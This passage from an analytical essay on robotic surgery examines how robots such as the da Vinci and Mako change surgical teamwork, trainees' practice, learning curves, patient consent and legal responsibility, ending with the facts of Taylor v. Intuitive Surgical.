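Randell and colleagues found that the changes varied a good deal with people's experience and with how well they knew each other. They also found that the new division of work did not persist when staff went back to operations without the robot. Both findings count against the simplest version of the relational view, in which a robot arrives and relations change in a predictable way. Randell and colleagues use a method called realist evaluation, which assumes that a technology gives people resources and that the result depends on what they do with them. They write this as

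context + mechanism = outcome

In the operation with the junior doctor, the context was an inexperienced assistant working beside an experienced practitioner. The mechanism was the practitioner taking on the guiding, and the outcome was that the operation went on with one person doing part of another's job. With two experienced people at the table, the same robot would probably have led to a different outcome.

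A defender of the instrumental view could say that this is a staffing problem, which the hospital can solve with a better rota. That is largely right and useful, but the hospital has this particular problem only because the surgeon has moved away from the table, so whoever plans the rota needs to know how the robot changes the team.

The robot is not the first machine to have such effects. Randell and colleagues cite a 2001 study of keyhole heart surgery by Amy Edmondson and colleagues, which found that surgeons went from giving orders to being one member of a more interdependent team.

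### When the team speaks up

Everyone in a robotic operating room can watch the operation on large monitors, including people who would see little from where they stand in open surgery. This gives the team more chances to notice a mistake, but the surgeon still has to listen when someone points one out.

On one day that Cheatle and colleagues observed, the team thought the surgeon was moving an instrument dangerously close to the patient's bladder. The first assistant told him to be careful, and the scrub nurse called out loudly. The surgeon dismissed the warnings and continued, and the observers couldn't tell whether he had changed course. In an interview, he recalled an earlier disagreement in which a team member had wanted to replace his judgment. He had relied on the hierarchy to settle it, but he said that looking back he wasn't sure, and that the other man "might've been right".

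This episode shows how the robot can change what people know without changing who decides. The surgeon relied on his team to see everything outside the picture for him, but treated their opinions about the picture itself as interference. The episode doesn't show that the team was right about the bladder, or that surgeons at consoles ignore warnings more often than surgeons at the table.

In *Embedding robotic surgery into routine practice and impacts on communication*, Randell, Honey and colleagues (2016) collected surgical teams' beliefs about the robot from 228 papers and 34 websites before starting their fieldwork. Many teams thought the surgeon's distance could harm communication and that standard phrases could help. Some also expected surgeons to make better decisions, since sitting comfortably may leave them less tired and stressed. The review did not test these beliefs, and many of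 the published reports came from enthusiasts at a single hospital.

The same review cites one study of surgery in general in which communication breakdowns contributed to 43% of adverse events, and another in which they contributed to 24% of malpractice claims that involved surgical errors. Two small comparisons found that surgeons and their teams talked significantly more during robotic operations than during laparoscopic ones.

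Together, these findings don't show that robots make surgery more dangerous. The extra talk may be a sign of trouble, or it may be how teams prevent trouble when they can't see each other's faces. For example, a nurse might say aloud what she would once have shown with a glance, which adds talk but perhaps doesn't make communication worse.

There is some indirect evidence on this. Randell and colleagues planned their work alongside a randomised trial of robotic and laparoscopic surgery for rectal cancer, almost certainly ROLARR, since David Jayne was a co-author. In ROLARR, complications during surgery were about equally common with and without the robot. If distance harmed communication in those operations, the teams made up for it, the robot's other advantages offset it, or the harm was too small for a trial of that size to detect. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need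 to record both communication and complications in each of many more operations than a fieldworker could watch.

### The company's specialist in the room

Every operation with Stryker's Mako adds a person to the team, the Mako Product Specialist, who looks after the machine, even though the surgeon stays at the table and holds the cutting tool. For *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration in Surgery*, Vermeulen, Caldwell and colleagues (2025) interviewed five of these specialists in Australia. Each had supported between 250 and more than 6,000 operations, so some had probably seen far more Mako operations than many of the surgeons they worked for.

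The specialist helps plan and carry out the operation, as well as keeping the machine running. According to Stryker's training page *Mako Product Specialist (MPS)*, the specialist checks the patient's scan before the operation, builds the virtual model of the bone and drafts the plan, although a team at Stryker may draft it for some procedures. The specialist then goes through the plan with the surgeon. During the operation, the specialist works the software, may advise on matching the model to the patient's real bone, and changes the plan when the surgeon asks. A companion page, *Surgeon*, states that the surgeon approves the plan, controls the arm and directs the specialist throughout.

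This complicates one defence of the instrumental view, the claim that when the Mako's arm resists, it only enforces a limit the surgeon set earlier. The surgeon approves the limit, but someone from the company has often drafted it. Surgeons who check the plan carefully are still in control of the cut. If a busy surgeon approves whatever appears on the screen, though, the plan is the surgeon's in name only. It would help to know how often surgeons change the draft, but five interviews with specialists can't establish that.

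The specialists were careful to respect the surgeon's authority. One said it was the surgeon's operation and "not our job to tell them what to do". Another would sometimes notice a surgeon struggling and "carefully suggest an alternative approach". Trust grew as surgeons and specialists worked together, and surgeons gave more responsibility to specialists they knew.

They also noticed that surgeons new to the Mako watch the patient, and the specialist has to tell them to move when the tool has left the permitted area and won't cut. Experienced surgeons mostly watch the screen and trust that it matches the bone. This is safe only if the tracking markers stay where the team fixed them. If someone bumps a marker, the image no longer matches the bone, and the team has to match them again from the start. Experienced surgeons therefore rely partly on other people to notice when a marker has been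 bumped.

Several of the specialists' complaints were about work that nobody else sees. They push the roughly 400-kilogram robot into place by hand. One said that none of the nurses at the hospital had proper training on the Mako, so the specialists taught them on the spot. On very hard bone, the saw vibrates so much that the system stops, sometimes repeatedly, which frustrates the surgeon. Some software faults require a complete restart in the middle of an operation, while everyone watches and the specialist tries to look calm. Vermeulen and colleagues note that earlier research found less strain on surgeons who used the Mako, and argue that some of the burden has moved to the specialists.

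Five people talking about their own job may overstate how much depends on them, but two other studies also include observation. Vermeulen, Dwyer and colleagues spent more than 80 hours in hospital, observed 15 Mako operations and held ten interviews for *The Choreography of Care* (2026). They found that responsibility passed between surgeon, nurses and specialist as the task changed, often through unspoken cues. They think it is a mistake to picture the operation as just a surgeon and a robot. In *The Invisible Work of Robotic Surgery* (2026), Vermeulen, Caldwell and colleagues used ten interviews and some observation to describe how specialists keep up the pace, make the machine's behaviour understandable to others and recover from breakdowns. Both studies come from one Australian research project and may share interviewees, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

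The da Vinci has no such specialist in the room, but Intuitive can follow the operation from a distance. Cheatle and colleagues describe OnSite, a subscription support service that sends a record of events to the company in California, including each press of a pedal, each handover of the controls to a trainee, and tiny tremors in a loosening joint. Engineers can then find faults early and change settings remotely. The first assistant was glad of the quick repairs and said of the company, "they watch everything we're doing". That somewhat overstates it, since he described a stream of codes, not a video. Still, hospital administrators buy the service, so surgeons may have little say over who receives a record of their work.

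### Why trainees get less practice

In this literature, trainees probably lose the most. Matt Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2018) combined a two-year comparative study of robotic and traditional surgery at five sites with an interview study at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. Trainees learned open surgery well in the usual way, by starting with small tasks and taking on more as they improved. When they learned robotic surgery the same way, only a minority became competent.

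Beane explains that an open operation usually takes four hands, so the surgeon needs the resident, who learns by helping. In UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020), he said the robot let an expert operate alone, which made the trainee "optional". Residents either held a suction tool at the bedside or watched from a second console. When they got the controls, the surgeon corrected them often, in front of everyone, and kept taking control back. Beane called this "helicopter" teaching.

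He estimated that residents got ten to twenty times less practice. At that rate, a resident who would have operated for two hours in open surgery would get six to twelve minutes. InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery*, which summarises a story in WIRED, mentions residents who sometimes had only five or ten minutes alone at the controls. The figures agree, though the WIRED story also relied on Beane's research.

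The residents who did learn used three methods, all of which bent the rules. Some specialised in robotics early, at the expense of general training. They practised for long hours on simulators and watched operations on YouTube, though their teachers valued practice on real cases. They also operated near the limit of their ability with little expert supervision, although hospital policy required it. Beane found that nobody punished or forbade these methods.

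The third method should worry a hospital most, because it puts patients at risk while a beginner learns without the help that the rules require. It also means that a hospital can't tell from its own training policy how its surgeons became competent. Beane warned in an article for The Conversation, *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* (2018), that the result could be a minority of very specialised experts and a majority losing the skill to do the work well.

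Beane did his fieldwork at leading American hospitals before 2018, when hospitals had far fewer robots. A more recent survey suggests that access is still limited. *Current training landscape for novice robotic surgeons* (2025) reports a survey of beginners in several countries, who were asked what share of their hospital's robotic operations was open to them for training. The most common answers were around 20–30% for cancer operations and 10–20% for others. Only four respondents, or 5%, could take part in all of them. If a hospital performed 500 robotic cancer operations a year and opened a quarter of them to trainees, ten trainees would have to share 125 operations.

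### Learning by eye

Cheatle and colleagues watched one surgeon teach in two ways during the same procedure. At the start, he put his hand over the resident's hand on the scalpel and they made the first cut together, so she could feel how hard to press. Later, at the consoles, he burned a row of small marks into the tissue and passed her the controls, and she cut from one mark to the next. She waited for his "okay" before each bite of the instrument, and he told her to take bigger ones.

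The second lesson had advantages, though the resident could not learn from it how the tissue felt. She saw exactly what the surgeon saw, magnified and in three dimensions, which is hard to arrange in open surgery. The surgeon could also place a green arrow on both screens to point at an ovary the size of an almond. Students elsewhere in the room could follow on the monitors.

Cheatle and colleagues conclude that students of robotic surgery never learn how different tissues feel. This seems too strong, because about half the operations they observed were not robotic, and trainees at those hospitals could still learn this from the other operations. The risk of missing it is greater for the residents Beane described, who gave up general training to specialise early in robotic surgery.

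Surgeons who train with the robot will still need the older skills. Surgeons in ROLARR converted about one robotic operation in twelve to open surgery, often because keyhole methods had become too difficult. A surgeon who has rarely done open surgery would then have to do it on a hard case. Surgeons who trained before the robot can fall back on what they learned, as the one with thousands of open hysterectomies could, so a department may not notice the problem until they retire.

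The robot also doesn't make all surgeons equally good, although the company calls it a "great democratizer". The first assistant whom Cheatle and colleagues interviewed thought some surgeons had reached their limit with the robot and might do better with ordinary keyhole instruments. When he saw their names on the schedule, he made sure extra support was available. This is one man's judgment, and he may be wrong about particular surgeons, but he had found a way to protect patients that no trial or training policy would record.

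### How many operations does it take?

Learning curves vary widely by operation and by what researchers measure. The pancreas and liver figures below come from *The Hidden Cost of Precision* (2026), the knee figures from *Evaluation of the learning curve in robot‐assisted knee arthroplasty* (2025), and the hernia figures from earlier studies cited in *Learning Curves for Robotic-Assisted Ventral Hernia Repair*.

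| Robotic operation | Operations before proficiency |
| --- | --- |
| Knee replacement | About 20 on average; studies range from 3 to 53 |
| Hernia repair | 25 to 43, judged mostly by operating time |
| Removing the tail of the pancreas | 20 to 30 |
| Removing the head of the pancreas | 40 to 60 |
| Removing part of the liver | 20 in one surgeon's series, and 65 for mastery; up to 100 for mastery of major operations in other series |

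Most of these studies look for the point where a measure such as operating time stops improving. A surgeon can become fast before becoming good, so their estimates of how many operations it takes to learn may be too low. The hernia study used a better measure, which was how often patients in US Medicare data needed another operation because the hernia had come back. Reoperations fell as surgeons gained experience with the robot, but few US surgeons were doing enough robotic repairs to match the average results of laparoscopic or open surgery.

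This is some of the clearest evidence that the way hospitals organise practice affects patients. Surgeons with enough experience could match the results of the older methods, so the evidence doesn't show that the robot itself is worse. But if most surgeons never get that experience, most patients won't benefit from it.

Hospitals decide who may use the robot through credentialing, which is formal permission for a surgeon to do a particular kind of operation. They can require far fewer operations than a surgeon needs to become proficient. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, reports that no universal, mandatory standard exists. The Society of Urologic Robotic Surgeons recommends at least three to five operations under an experienced observer before a surgeon works independently, and 20 to 24 operations a year after that. Intuitive provides training in the United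 States but has no legal authority to require certification before it sells a machine.

Suppose a pancreatic surgeon followed the urologists' rule and did five observed operations, then 24 a year. Reaching 60 would take a little over two more years, during which the surgeon would operate independently on 55 patients while still learning. The example mixes two specialties, and a sensible hospital would ask more of a pancreatic surgeon. Still, it shows why a few observed operations don't establish proficiency. They may serve the more modest purpose of identifying a surgeon who is clearly unsafe.

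European bowel surgeons have proposed stricter rules in the *European Society of Coloproctology guideline on training in robotic colorectal surgery* (2024). Surgeons would progress from simulators through laboratory work to observed operations, with a formal assessment before they operate unsupervised. The guideline also endorses reviewing videos of surgeons' operations and tracking their complications. It acknowledges that no data yet link credentialing to surgeons' performance or patients' outcomes. Given what the hernia study found about experience, it is reasonable to expect stricter rules to help, but nobody has shown how much they do.

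Good preparation may shorten the learning curve considerably. According to the medicolegal review, an expert consensus found that earlier laparoscopic experience, simulator training and structured supervision could cut it from more than 150 operations to as few as 12 to 15 for selected procedures. Those figures are extremes and may not be comparable. In one study in the knee review, inexperienced surgeons needed up to 50 operations, which also suggests that experience shortens the curve. But if trainees spend more of their time around the robot, the next generation of surgeons will have less laparoscopic experience to rely on.

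### Second consoles and simulators

The usual remedies are a second console for trainees and practice on a simulator. With two consoles, a surgeon can hand over the controls for a single step and take them back within seconds if something goes wrong, which should make surgeons more willing to let beginners try. But Beane's residents often had a second console already, and still spent much of the time watching. The ease of taking back control also made helicopter teaching possible.

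Under the 2025 curriculum of the surgical residency programme at the University of California, San Francisco, residents still sit at the second console "at the discretion of the attending surgeon", either to observe or to do specific tasks. The programme expects them to practise on simulators whenever possible so that they are ready when the chance comes. This makes official the simulator practice that the residents Beane studied did on their own initiative. That is an improvement, but it doesn't guarantee residents any time on a patient.

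Surgeons have understandable reasons to keep the controls. A slow trainee lengthens the operation, which keeps the patient asleep for longer and costs the hospital money. The surgeon also remains in charge of the patient's care, and a resident can do damage quickly. During the search for the ovary, the surgeon suddenly called out to the trainee to stop and look at a blood vessel. Cheatle and colleagues note that a nicked vessel quickly fills the cavity with blood and blocks the camera's view.

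A hospital could instead require each resident to do a minimum amount of work at the controls before finishing training, such as a certain number of minutes or complete steps. It would have to accept that some operations would take longer. It could check the minimum fairly easily because the da Vinci already logs each handover between consoles. In open surgery, two people's hands are in the wound together, so nobody could measure a trainee's share as exactly.

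## Does the robot change the relationship between surgeon and patient?

Patients are asleep while the surgeon uses the robot, so it can't affect them in the way it affects the nurse at the bedside or the trainee at the second console. It could change their relationship with the surgeon only through how the surgeon behaves or what patients believe about the machine before and after the operation.

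### Distance and touch

Haltaufderheide and colleagues describe the usual worry among other writers, that a surgeon at a console, at a distance from the patient, may feel less bound to the patient and come to treat the patient as an object to work on. Ergur and Çobanoğlu (2020), in *Sihirli dokunuştan temassız sağaltıma hasta-hekim ilişkisinin dönüşümü*, interviewed 15 surgeons in Istanbul and Kocaeli, most of whom had done around 200 da Vinci operations. They argue that these surgeons now deal with a two-dimensional image of the patient's body instead of the body itself, and that this objectifies the patient.

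The da Vinci gives surgeons a three-dimensional picture, while those doing ordinary keyhole surgery (laparoscopy) usually work from a flat screen. If looking at an image turns patients into objects, laparoscopy did so before robots were introduced. *Ethics in the operating room*, a 2024 systematic review, found a similar tension in writing about all kinds of surgery, between the sterile, objectifying conditions of the room and the humanity of the people in it. Patients may also want their surgeon to think only about tissue during the operation. It would be worse if the same attitude shaped the decision to operate or the conversation afterwards, but the Turkish interviews don't show that it does.

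The common reply is that surgeons and patients build their relationship while the patient is awake. Ergur and Çobanoğlu themselves support this, concluding that touch outside the operation still helps surgeons win the trust of patients who face a risk of death. Patients' accounts also support it. In *From expectations to experiences* (2025), Jauniaux, Anand and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of what patients and the public think of robotic surgery. Between 85% and 98% of patients reported benefits from their robotic operations, and in interviews patients linked good experiences to communication, reassurance and the care they received from the wider staff.

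Haltaufderheide and colleagues found that the writers in their review seemed less concerned about the relationship between surgeon and patient than about other issues, partly because any distancing may end when the operation does. That is a fair reason, but before surgery the patient and surgeon largely discuss what will happen while the patient is unconscious and can't check, so the patient has to trust the surgeon to act as agreed.

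### Authority over someone else's body

The ethicist Laurence McCullough explains this trust by describing the surgeon as a fiduciary. The term comes from Roman law and means someone who holds a right in trust for another person, according to *Fiduciary*, a glossary entry from Washington University in St. Louis. Surgeons have to injure patients to heal them, and patients entrust themselves completely to surgeons. As Haltaufderheide and colleagues summarise McCullough's argument, surgeons may have this authority only while they serve the patient's interests and maintain the necessary skill, knowledge and judgement.

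The robot affects both conditions. Skill with an older method doesn't entitle a surgeon to operate alone on their first day at the console. Trustworthiness is harder to maintain when the evidence for the robot is unclear, or when the surgeon takes money from its maker. A surgeon can therefore lose some authority by switching to the robot, even if it is only a tool.

The fiduciary account also helps explain Angelos's case of a robotic operation that benefits only the surgeon. A surgeon who proposed the operation without saying whom it would benefit would betray the patient's trust, even if the operation went perfectly. If the patient knew the reason, they might still agree, as some people agree to help with teaching.

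### Who do patients think is operating?

Many patients don't know what the surgeon does in a robotic operation, but estimates of how many vary widely. Jauniaux and colleagues reviewed studies covering 4,033 people. In the studies that included these questions, 10% to 30% of people believed the robot was completely autonomous, and up to 67.5% did not understand how robotic surgery works.

These figures measure different mistakes. In a survey of 219 American women by Irani and colleagues, 67.5% were unaware that the surgeon directly controls the robot's arms, according to *Gender differences in understanding and acceptance of robot-assisted surgery* (McDermott, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019). Someone can be unaware of this without believing that the robot works alone.

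The wording of the answers also matters. *Knowledge, Attitude, Awareness, and Future Expectations of Robotic Surgery*, a 2024 survey of 304 Saudi patients, reported that 56.9% wrongly thought the robot was autonomous. But that total includes 14.1% who said the surgeon tells the robot what to do, which is close to correct for a da Vinci. Without them the figure is about 43%. In *Robotic-assisted surgery in Egypt* (2025), only 13.2% of 539 patients thought the robot operates while a surgeon stands by. But only 30.4% had heard of robotic surgery, so the low figure doesn't mean the others understood it.

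*Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery* (2026) has a similar problem. More than two-thirds of respondents believed the robot could perform most or all of the surgery, but "perform" could mean helping physically or making decisions. A clearer finding is that three of 15 patients who had had robot-assisted surgery were unsure whether a robot had taken part. In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 people who had recently had operations at an American hospital. Eight didn't know whether a robot had assisted.

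At a cautious estimate, a sizeable minority of people think the robot operates by itself, and many more have no clear idea who does what. A patient who believes the robot performs the surgery has little reason to ask about the surgeon's experience, and may later credit or blame the robot for the surgeon's work.

### Trust in the surgeon and trust in the machine

McDermott and colleagues interviewed 12 men and 13 women in Britain, aged 19 to 26, about robotic surgery. Most of the men had heard of it, but only two correctly understood the surgeon's role. The men were generally calmer about the idea, and some pictured the robot as a kind of person. The women more often distrusted it and found it dehumanising.

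One woman of 24 wanted to meet her surgeon face to face and asked how she could get that satisfaction from a robot. She expected a third person to tell her what the robot would do, but she would in fact meet the surgeon who would operate it. Her fear of losing the relationship came from a misunderstanding, which one ordinary consultation could correct.

The difference between men and women is less certain. McDermott and colleagues recruited volunteers through Facebook and personal contacts, and none took part as patients. They also asked the women about gynaecological surgery and the men about prostate surgery, so the difference may be partly due to the operations. Wu and colleagues found no significant link between any demographic characteristic and willingness to have surgery with a partly autonomous robot, but their sample of 50 people was too small to rule one out.

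Many of the 50 patients in Wu and colleagues' study said they would be more willing to accept the robot if a surgeon they trusted recommended it. One said she couldn't have a personal connection with a machine, whereas her surgeon had made her feel confident. A few saw no ethical problem and called the robot "just another tool in the toolbox". The researchers contacted 572 people to recruit these 50, so those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

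Other research suggests that people can trust surgeons who use robots without trusting robotic surgery. Jauniaux and colleagues describe a survey by Muaddi and colleagues of 362 members of the public. In that survey, 55.2% thought surgeons who use robots more competent and 53.5% thought them more trustworthy, but 62% still preferred laparoscopic surgery. About 72% thought an error more likely with the robot. *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery*, a 2025 American survey, also linked attitudes mainly to concerns about safety and reliability. Much of the public's doubt therefore concerns whether the instrument works, which trials and clear explanations can address.

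### What advertising does

Most patients hear about the robot before they meet the surgeon. In Jauniaux and colleagues' review, television and the internet were the main sources of information.

Wording alone can influence which surgery people choose. Dixon and colleagues, whose study is also in Jauniaux and colleagues' review, asked 38 Canadians to consider robotic and laparoscopic bowel surgery. Phrases such as "state of the art" and "innovative" made them significantly more likely to choose the robot, regardless of the clinical evidence. The sample is small, but hospitals presumably use such phrases because they persuade patients.

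A larger study, in which Pagani and colleagues surveyed 588 members of the public about joint replacement, found a more worrying preference. *Patient Perceptions of Robotic-Assisted Hip and Knee Arthroplasty Among Orthopaedic Outpatient Attendees*, a 2026 Irish survey, reports that nearly half of them would choose a surgeon who did few operations but used a robot over one who did many without it. The Irish researchers see the influence of marketing here, although the preference alone can't show where it came from. The hernia study's findings about experience suggest that this is a poor way to choose a surgeon.

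Educational material can also persuade. In one study reviewed by Jauniaux and colleagues, 75.0% of people who watched an information video chose the robot, against 31.3% with conventional counselling. The video may have corrected unfounded fears or worked as an advertisement. In *Expectations of and willingness to pay for robotic‐assisted surgery*, Thomas, Baunacke and colleagues surveyed people before and after a live presentation. They concluded that it could improve understanding but warned about the risk of persuasion. A hospital could check its own video by asking viewers who controls the robot, what the alternatives are and where the evidence is weak. The video is advertising if more viewers choose the robot but can't answer these questions.

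The surgeon is in the best position to correct a misleading advertisement, but has the least commercial reason to do so when the advertisement has made the patient want the robot. On McCullough's account, the surgeon should correct it anyway, since a fiduciary can't take advantage of a false belief just because it makes the patient easier to convince.

### What to say before the operation

Patients first need to know who does what. *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery* recommends explaining who chooses a screw's path, how the system guides it and how the surgeon checks it, and then asking the patient to describe these roles. Asking helps because people often nod at explanations they haven't understood. For a da Vinci, the surgeon might say, "I control the instruments from a few metres away. I can see very well but can't feel much, and my assistant will be beside you."

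MedPro Group's *The Essential Role of Informed Consent in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, a checklist from a malpractice insurer, adds the risks for this particular patient, how the other methods compare, and what will happen in an emergency. The comparison matters most because every operation has risks, and a patient who hears only the robot's can't weigh the options. A patient about to have a robotic gallbladder removal, for example, should hear that bile duct injuries have been rarer with laparoscopy.

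Surgeons have sometimes not fully explained to patients how the risks of robotic surgery compare with those of open surgery. *Discussing surgical innovation with patients*, a 2020 British study, cites the inquest into the death of the first person in the UK to have robot-assisted heart surgery. The inquest found that the patient had not been fully informed of the risk compared with open surgery.

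Patients want most of this information. Wu and colleagues asked interviewees what they would need to know before agreeing to a partly autonomous robot. Of these, 98% wanted to know how the surgeon would use it, 88% wanted to know the risk of unexpected complications, and 86% asked about the team's experience. Several compared the robot to a trainee, since either might do part of the surgeon's work.

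### Should surgeons disclose their experience?

Most writers in the 2025 review think surgeons should tell patients how much experience they have with the robot. Haltaufderheide and colleagues point out that this may be a double standard. Results in every kind of surgery depend on the surgeon's experience, yet surgeons rarely volunteer their own record. The profession also openly accepts that beginners operate. The American College of Surgeons (2018) describes "graded responsibility", under which senior surgeons decide which tasks a trainee may perform.

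The best evidence on what patients want comes from Char, Hills and colleagues (2013), in *Informed consent for innovative surgery*. They asked 383 patients at surgical clinics in San Francisco, and 85 surgeons, to imagine an operation to remove part of the liver. Participants rated 16 kinds of information for open, laparoscopic and robotic surgery on a scale from one to six, where six meant that a patient could not decide without it. The table shows how many participants gave a six to some of these items.

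| Information | Patients, open surgery | Patients, robotic surgery | Surgeons, open surgery | Surgeons, robotic surgery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether it is the surgeon's first time | 79% | 78% | 55% | 64% |
| How often the surgeon has done it | 63% | 68% | 25% | 41% |
| The surgeon's own results | 63% | 67% | 34% | 44% |
| Whether the procedure is new or standard | 57% | 63% | 51% | 65% |
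| Technical details | 48% | 57% | 13% | 20% |

Patients wanted to know whether an operation was the surgeon's first just as often for open surgery as for robotic surgery. Surgeons, however, treated robotic surgery as a special case, especially when asked whether patients needed to know how often they had done the procedure. If consistency is the goal, these results support telling patients about a first operation of any kind, rather than staying silent about robotic ones.

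There are also reasons to be stricter about the robot than about a trainee's first operation. A surgeon who is new to the robot can often do the same operation well by an older method, so the patient can choose between a practised technique and a new one, whereas a trainee has no practised technique to offer. Patients may also assume that a surgeon with a long career is experienced with the robot, or, like many people in Pagani and colleagues' survey, that the robot makes up for a lack of practice.

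A patient told only that the surgeon is "approved to use the robot" learns very little about the surgeon's experience with it. Haltaufderheide and colleagues cite an analysis of 42 American training policies that required, on average, only 3.24 robotic cases before a surgeon could begin independent work.

Char and colleagues' findings have limits. Participants gave up nothing by rating an item as essential, and patients rated most items highly. The patients were also generally well educated, had recently had surgery and were judging an imaginary operation. The survey took place in 2009 and 2010, when robotic liver surgery was very new, so the answers may not apply to a routine prostate removal today.

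A surgeon's case count can also be hard to interpret. Thirty operations might be plenty for hernia repair but too few for pancreatic surgery. Of Wu and colleagues' interviewees, 86% wanted to know their own team's experience, but only 56% wanted to know how many cases a team needs to become competent. Without that benchmark, the team's own count means little. Sullins adds that surgeons new to the robot may not know all its risks, and so can't disclose them. Char and colleagues suggest that surgeons also describe their results in similar operations, their special training and any expert who will assist, which would give a patient more information than the count alone.

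Surgeons shouldn't limit what they tell patients to what patients ask for. About half of the patients in Char and colleagues' study thought it essential to know whether the surgeon was a paid consultant, fewer than wanted to know whether the surgeon was doing the operation for the first time. A surgeon whose income from the robot's maker could affect the recommendation should still disclose it, because the patient can't judge the surgeon's loyalty without knowing about that income.

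### A triangle of surgeon, patient and machine

Giuseppe Zimmitti and colleagues propose a wider model in *Humanization of Surgical Care in the Robotic Age*. They picture surgical care as a triangle with the patient, the surgeon and the technology at its corners. Trust and communication link the surgeon and patient. The surgeon's relationship with the machine affects how well the surgeon works, while the patient's relationship with it consists mainly of what the patient expects and imagines. The model shows how the robot can affect a relationship even when the patient is awake and the machine is in another room.

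Zimmitti and colleagues call the technology an "active mediator" and also advise surgeons to make clear to patients that robots are "surgeon-controlled instruments". The two descriptions are compatible, because a robot whose movements the surgeon commands can still affect perception, trust and conversation. Patients need to hear both, since those told only that the surgeon controls the robot may not think to ask about practice, touch or the assistant's role.

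Their word "actors" causes more trouble. They describe patient, surgeon and technology as three interacting actors, but they would want the surgeon to correct a patient who spoke of the robot as an actor in the operation. They could avoid the problem by saying that the technology influences the patient and surgeon without acting on its own.

A surgeon also can't work out from the triangle what to correct. In one of Zimmitti and colleagues' examples, a patient believes the robot operates by itself, which they call an imbalance between patient and technology. But the belief is mistaken only because the surgeon controls the robot, and the triangle doesn't include that fact. They present the triangle as a theory for others to test, based on a narrative review that didn't formally assess the quality of the studies. They also accept that nobody knows how common this misconception is across specialties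 and countries.

### When the surgeon is in another city

The reply that the relationship forms outside the operation is hardest to defend for remote surgery, because the surgeon may also be absent before and after the operation. In 2001 Jacques Marescaux, in New York, used a robot called Zeus to remove the gallbladder of a woman in Strasbourg. The Vattikuti Foundation's *Unified Standards for Remote Surgery* (2025) mentions later successes in Canada, India, the United States and Europe, and reports that surgeons and industry leaders published technical guidelines in June 2025.

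In *Identifying barriers in telesurgery by studying current team practices in robot-assisted surgery*, Elprama, Kilpi and colleagues considered what would change if the surgeon were elsewhere. They had no remote operations to watch, so they observed 14 ordinary ones in Belgium, nine of them robotic. Surgeons normally visit patients beforehand to explain and reassure, and see them again afterwards. A remote surgeon could do this by video or leave it to a local colleague, but Elprama and colleagues weren't sure patients would welcome either.

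A local surgeon also has to be ready to open the patient if there is sudden bleeding, so the patient depends on both the remote expert and the local surgeon. If the hospital called in the expert because the operation is rare, the local surgeon may seldom have done it. On the fiduciary account, the patient needs reason to trust both, so a consent form that gives only the expert's record leaves out the surgeon whose skill would matter most in an emergency.

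Van Wynsberghe took four elements of care from Tronto, and distance between surgeon and patient threatens some of them more than others. Competence may improve, since a patient in a small town can have a better surgeon. Attentiveness is more at risk. The vascular surgeons interviewed for *Exploring what is reasonable* (2023) considered a face-to-face meeting essential, because a patient's movement, voice and eyes helped them judge how much surgery that person could stand. A surgeon who has seen only scans must rely on someone else for these observations. Responsibility and responsiveness depend on who responds if the patient has a fever three days after the operation.

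The relationship between surgeon and patient depends on more than how far apart they are during the operation. A surgeon who examined a patient in person, then travelled home and operated from there the following week, would know that patient better than a surgeon at the table who had met them ten minutes earlier. Hospitals can arrange for surgeon and patient to meet in person separately from the operation, at least where travel is possible.

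All the patients in Wu and colleagues' study wanted their surgeon physically present, although they were asked about partly autonomous robots, not remote ones. Some also saw possible benefits in remote surgery. One had travelled four hours for her operation and liked the idea of having it in her own town. The surgeon-ethicist Peter Angelos, quoted by Stacey Kusterbeck, notes that remote operations are largely limited to keyhole procedures, a small share of all surgery. A town that relied on remote operations would still need its own surgeons, who are the obvious people to meet the patient beforehand and stay afterwards.

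## Who is responsible when a robotic operation goes wrong?

On the instrumental view, if a robotic operation injures a patient, the surgeon is responsible for how well they used the robot, and the maker is responsible for defects in it. The law mostly starts from the same rule. According to *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022), a patient can sue the maker under product liability law if, for example, a piece of the robot falls into the body. If the robot worked but the surgeon or the team used it wrongly, the patient can sue them for malpractice.

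The rule applies even to a robot that makes no decisions, such as the da Vinci. A loose joint or a programming error can move the instrument's tip somewhere the surgeon didn't direct it. The surgeon would then be blameless, unless they had noticed the problem and continued operating.

"Responsible" can mean that someone deserves blame or that someone has to pay. Haltaufderheide and colleagues report that Datteri, who writes on the philosophy of science, distinguished the two kinds of responsibility in 2013 and thought they could apply to different people. For example, a hospital may have to pay for a nurse's mistake even though its managers did nothing wrong.

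Responsibility after an injury also differs from the duties people have beforehand. A hospital that lets untrained staff assist at robotic operations fails in its duty even if every patient recovers. Lawsuits reveal such failures only when somebody gets hurt.

### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

In September 2008, Fred Taylor had his cancerous prostate removed with a da Vinci robot at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State. The facts below come from Justice Owens's opinion for the state Supreme Court in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017).

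Taylor's surgeon, Scott Bildsten, had done between 80 and 100 open prostate removals over 15 years. He had done only two with the robot, both under an experienced observer, and Taylor was his first robotic patient without an observer. Intuitive's training required two operations, and Harrison asked for no more. Experts later testified that surgeons need to do 150 to 250 operations before they become confident with the robot.

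Intuitive advised new users to start with simple cases, but Taylor's was not simple. Its guidelines called for a body mass index below 30, and his was 39. They also advised against operating on people with previous lower abdominal surgery, which he had had three times. Intuitive warned that it was unsafe to operate without tilting the patient steeply head-down, but Bildsten decided against the tilt because of Taylor's weight. Bildsten acknowledged that he knew Taylor "was not an optimal candidate".

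During the operation, Bildsten found a tear in Taylor's rectum. He switched to open surgery, and a second surgeon repaired the tear. Taylor's lungs and kidneys failed for a time, and he developed an infection. He was left incontinent, with a colostomy bag, and could no longer walk without help. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

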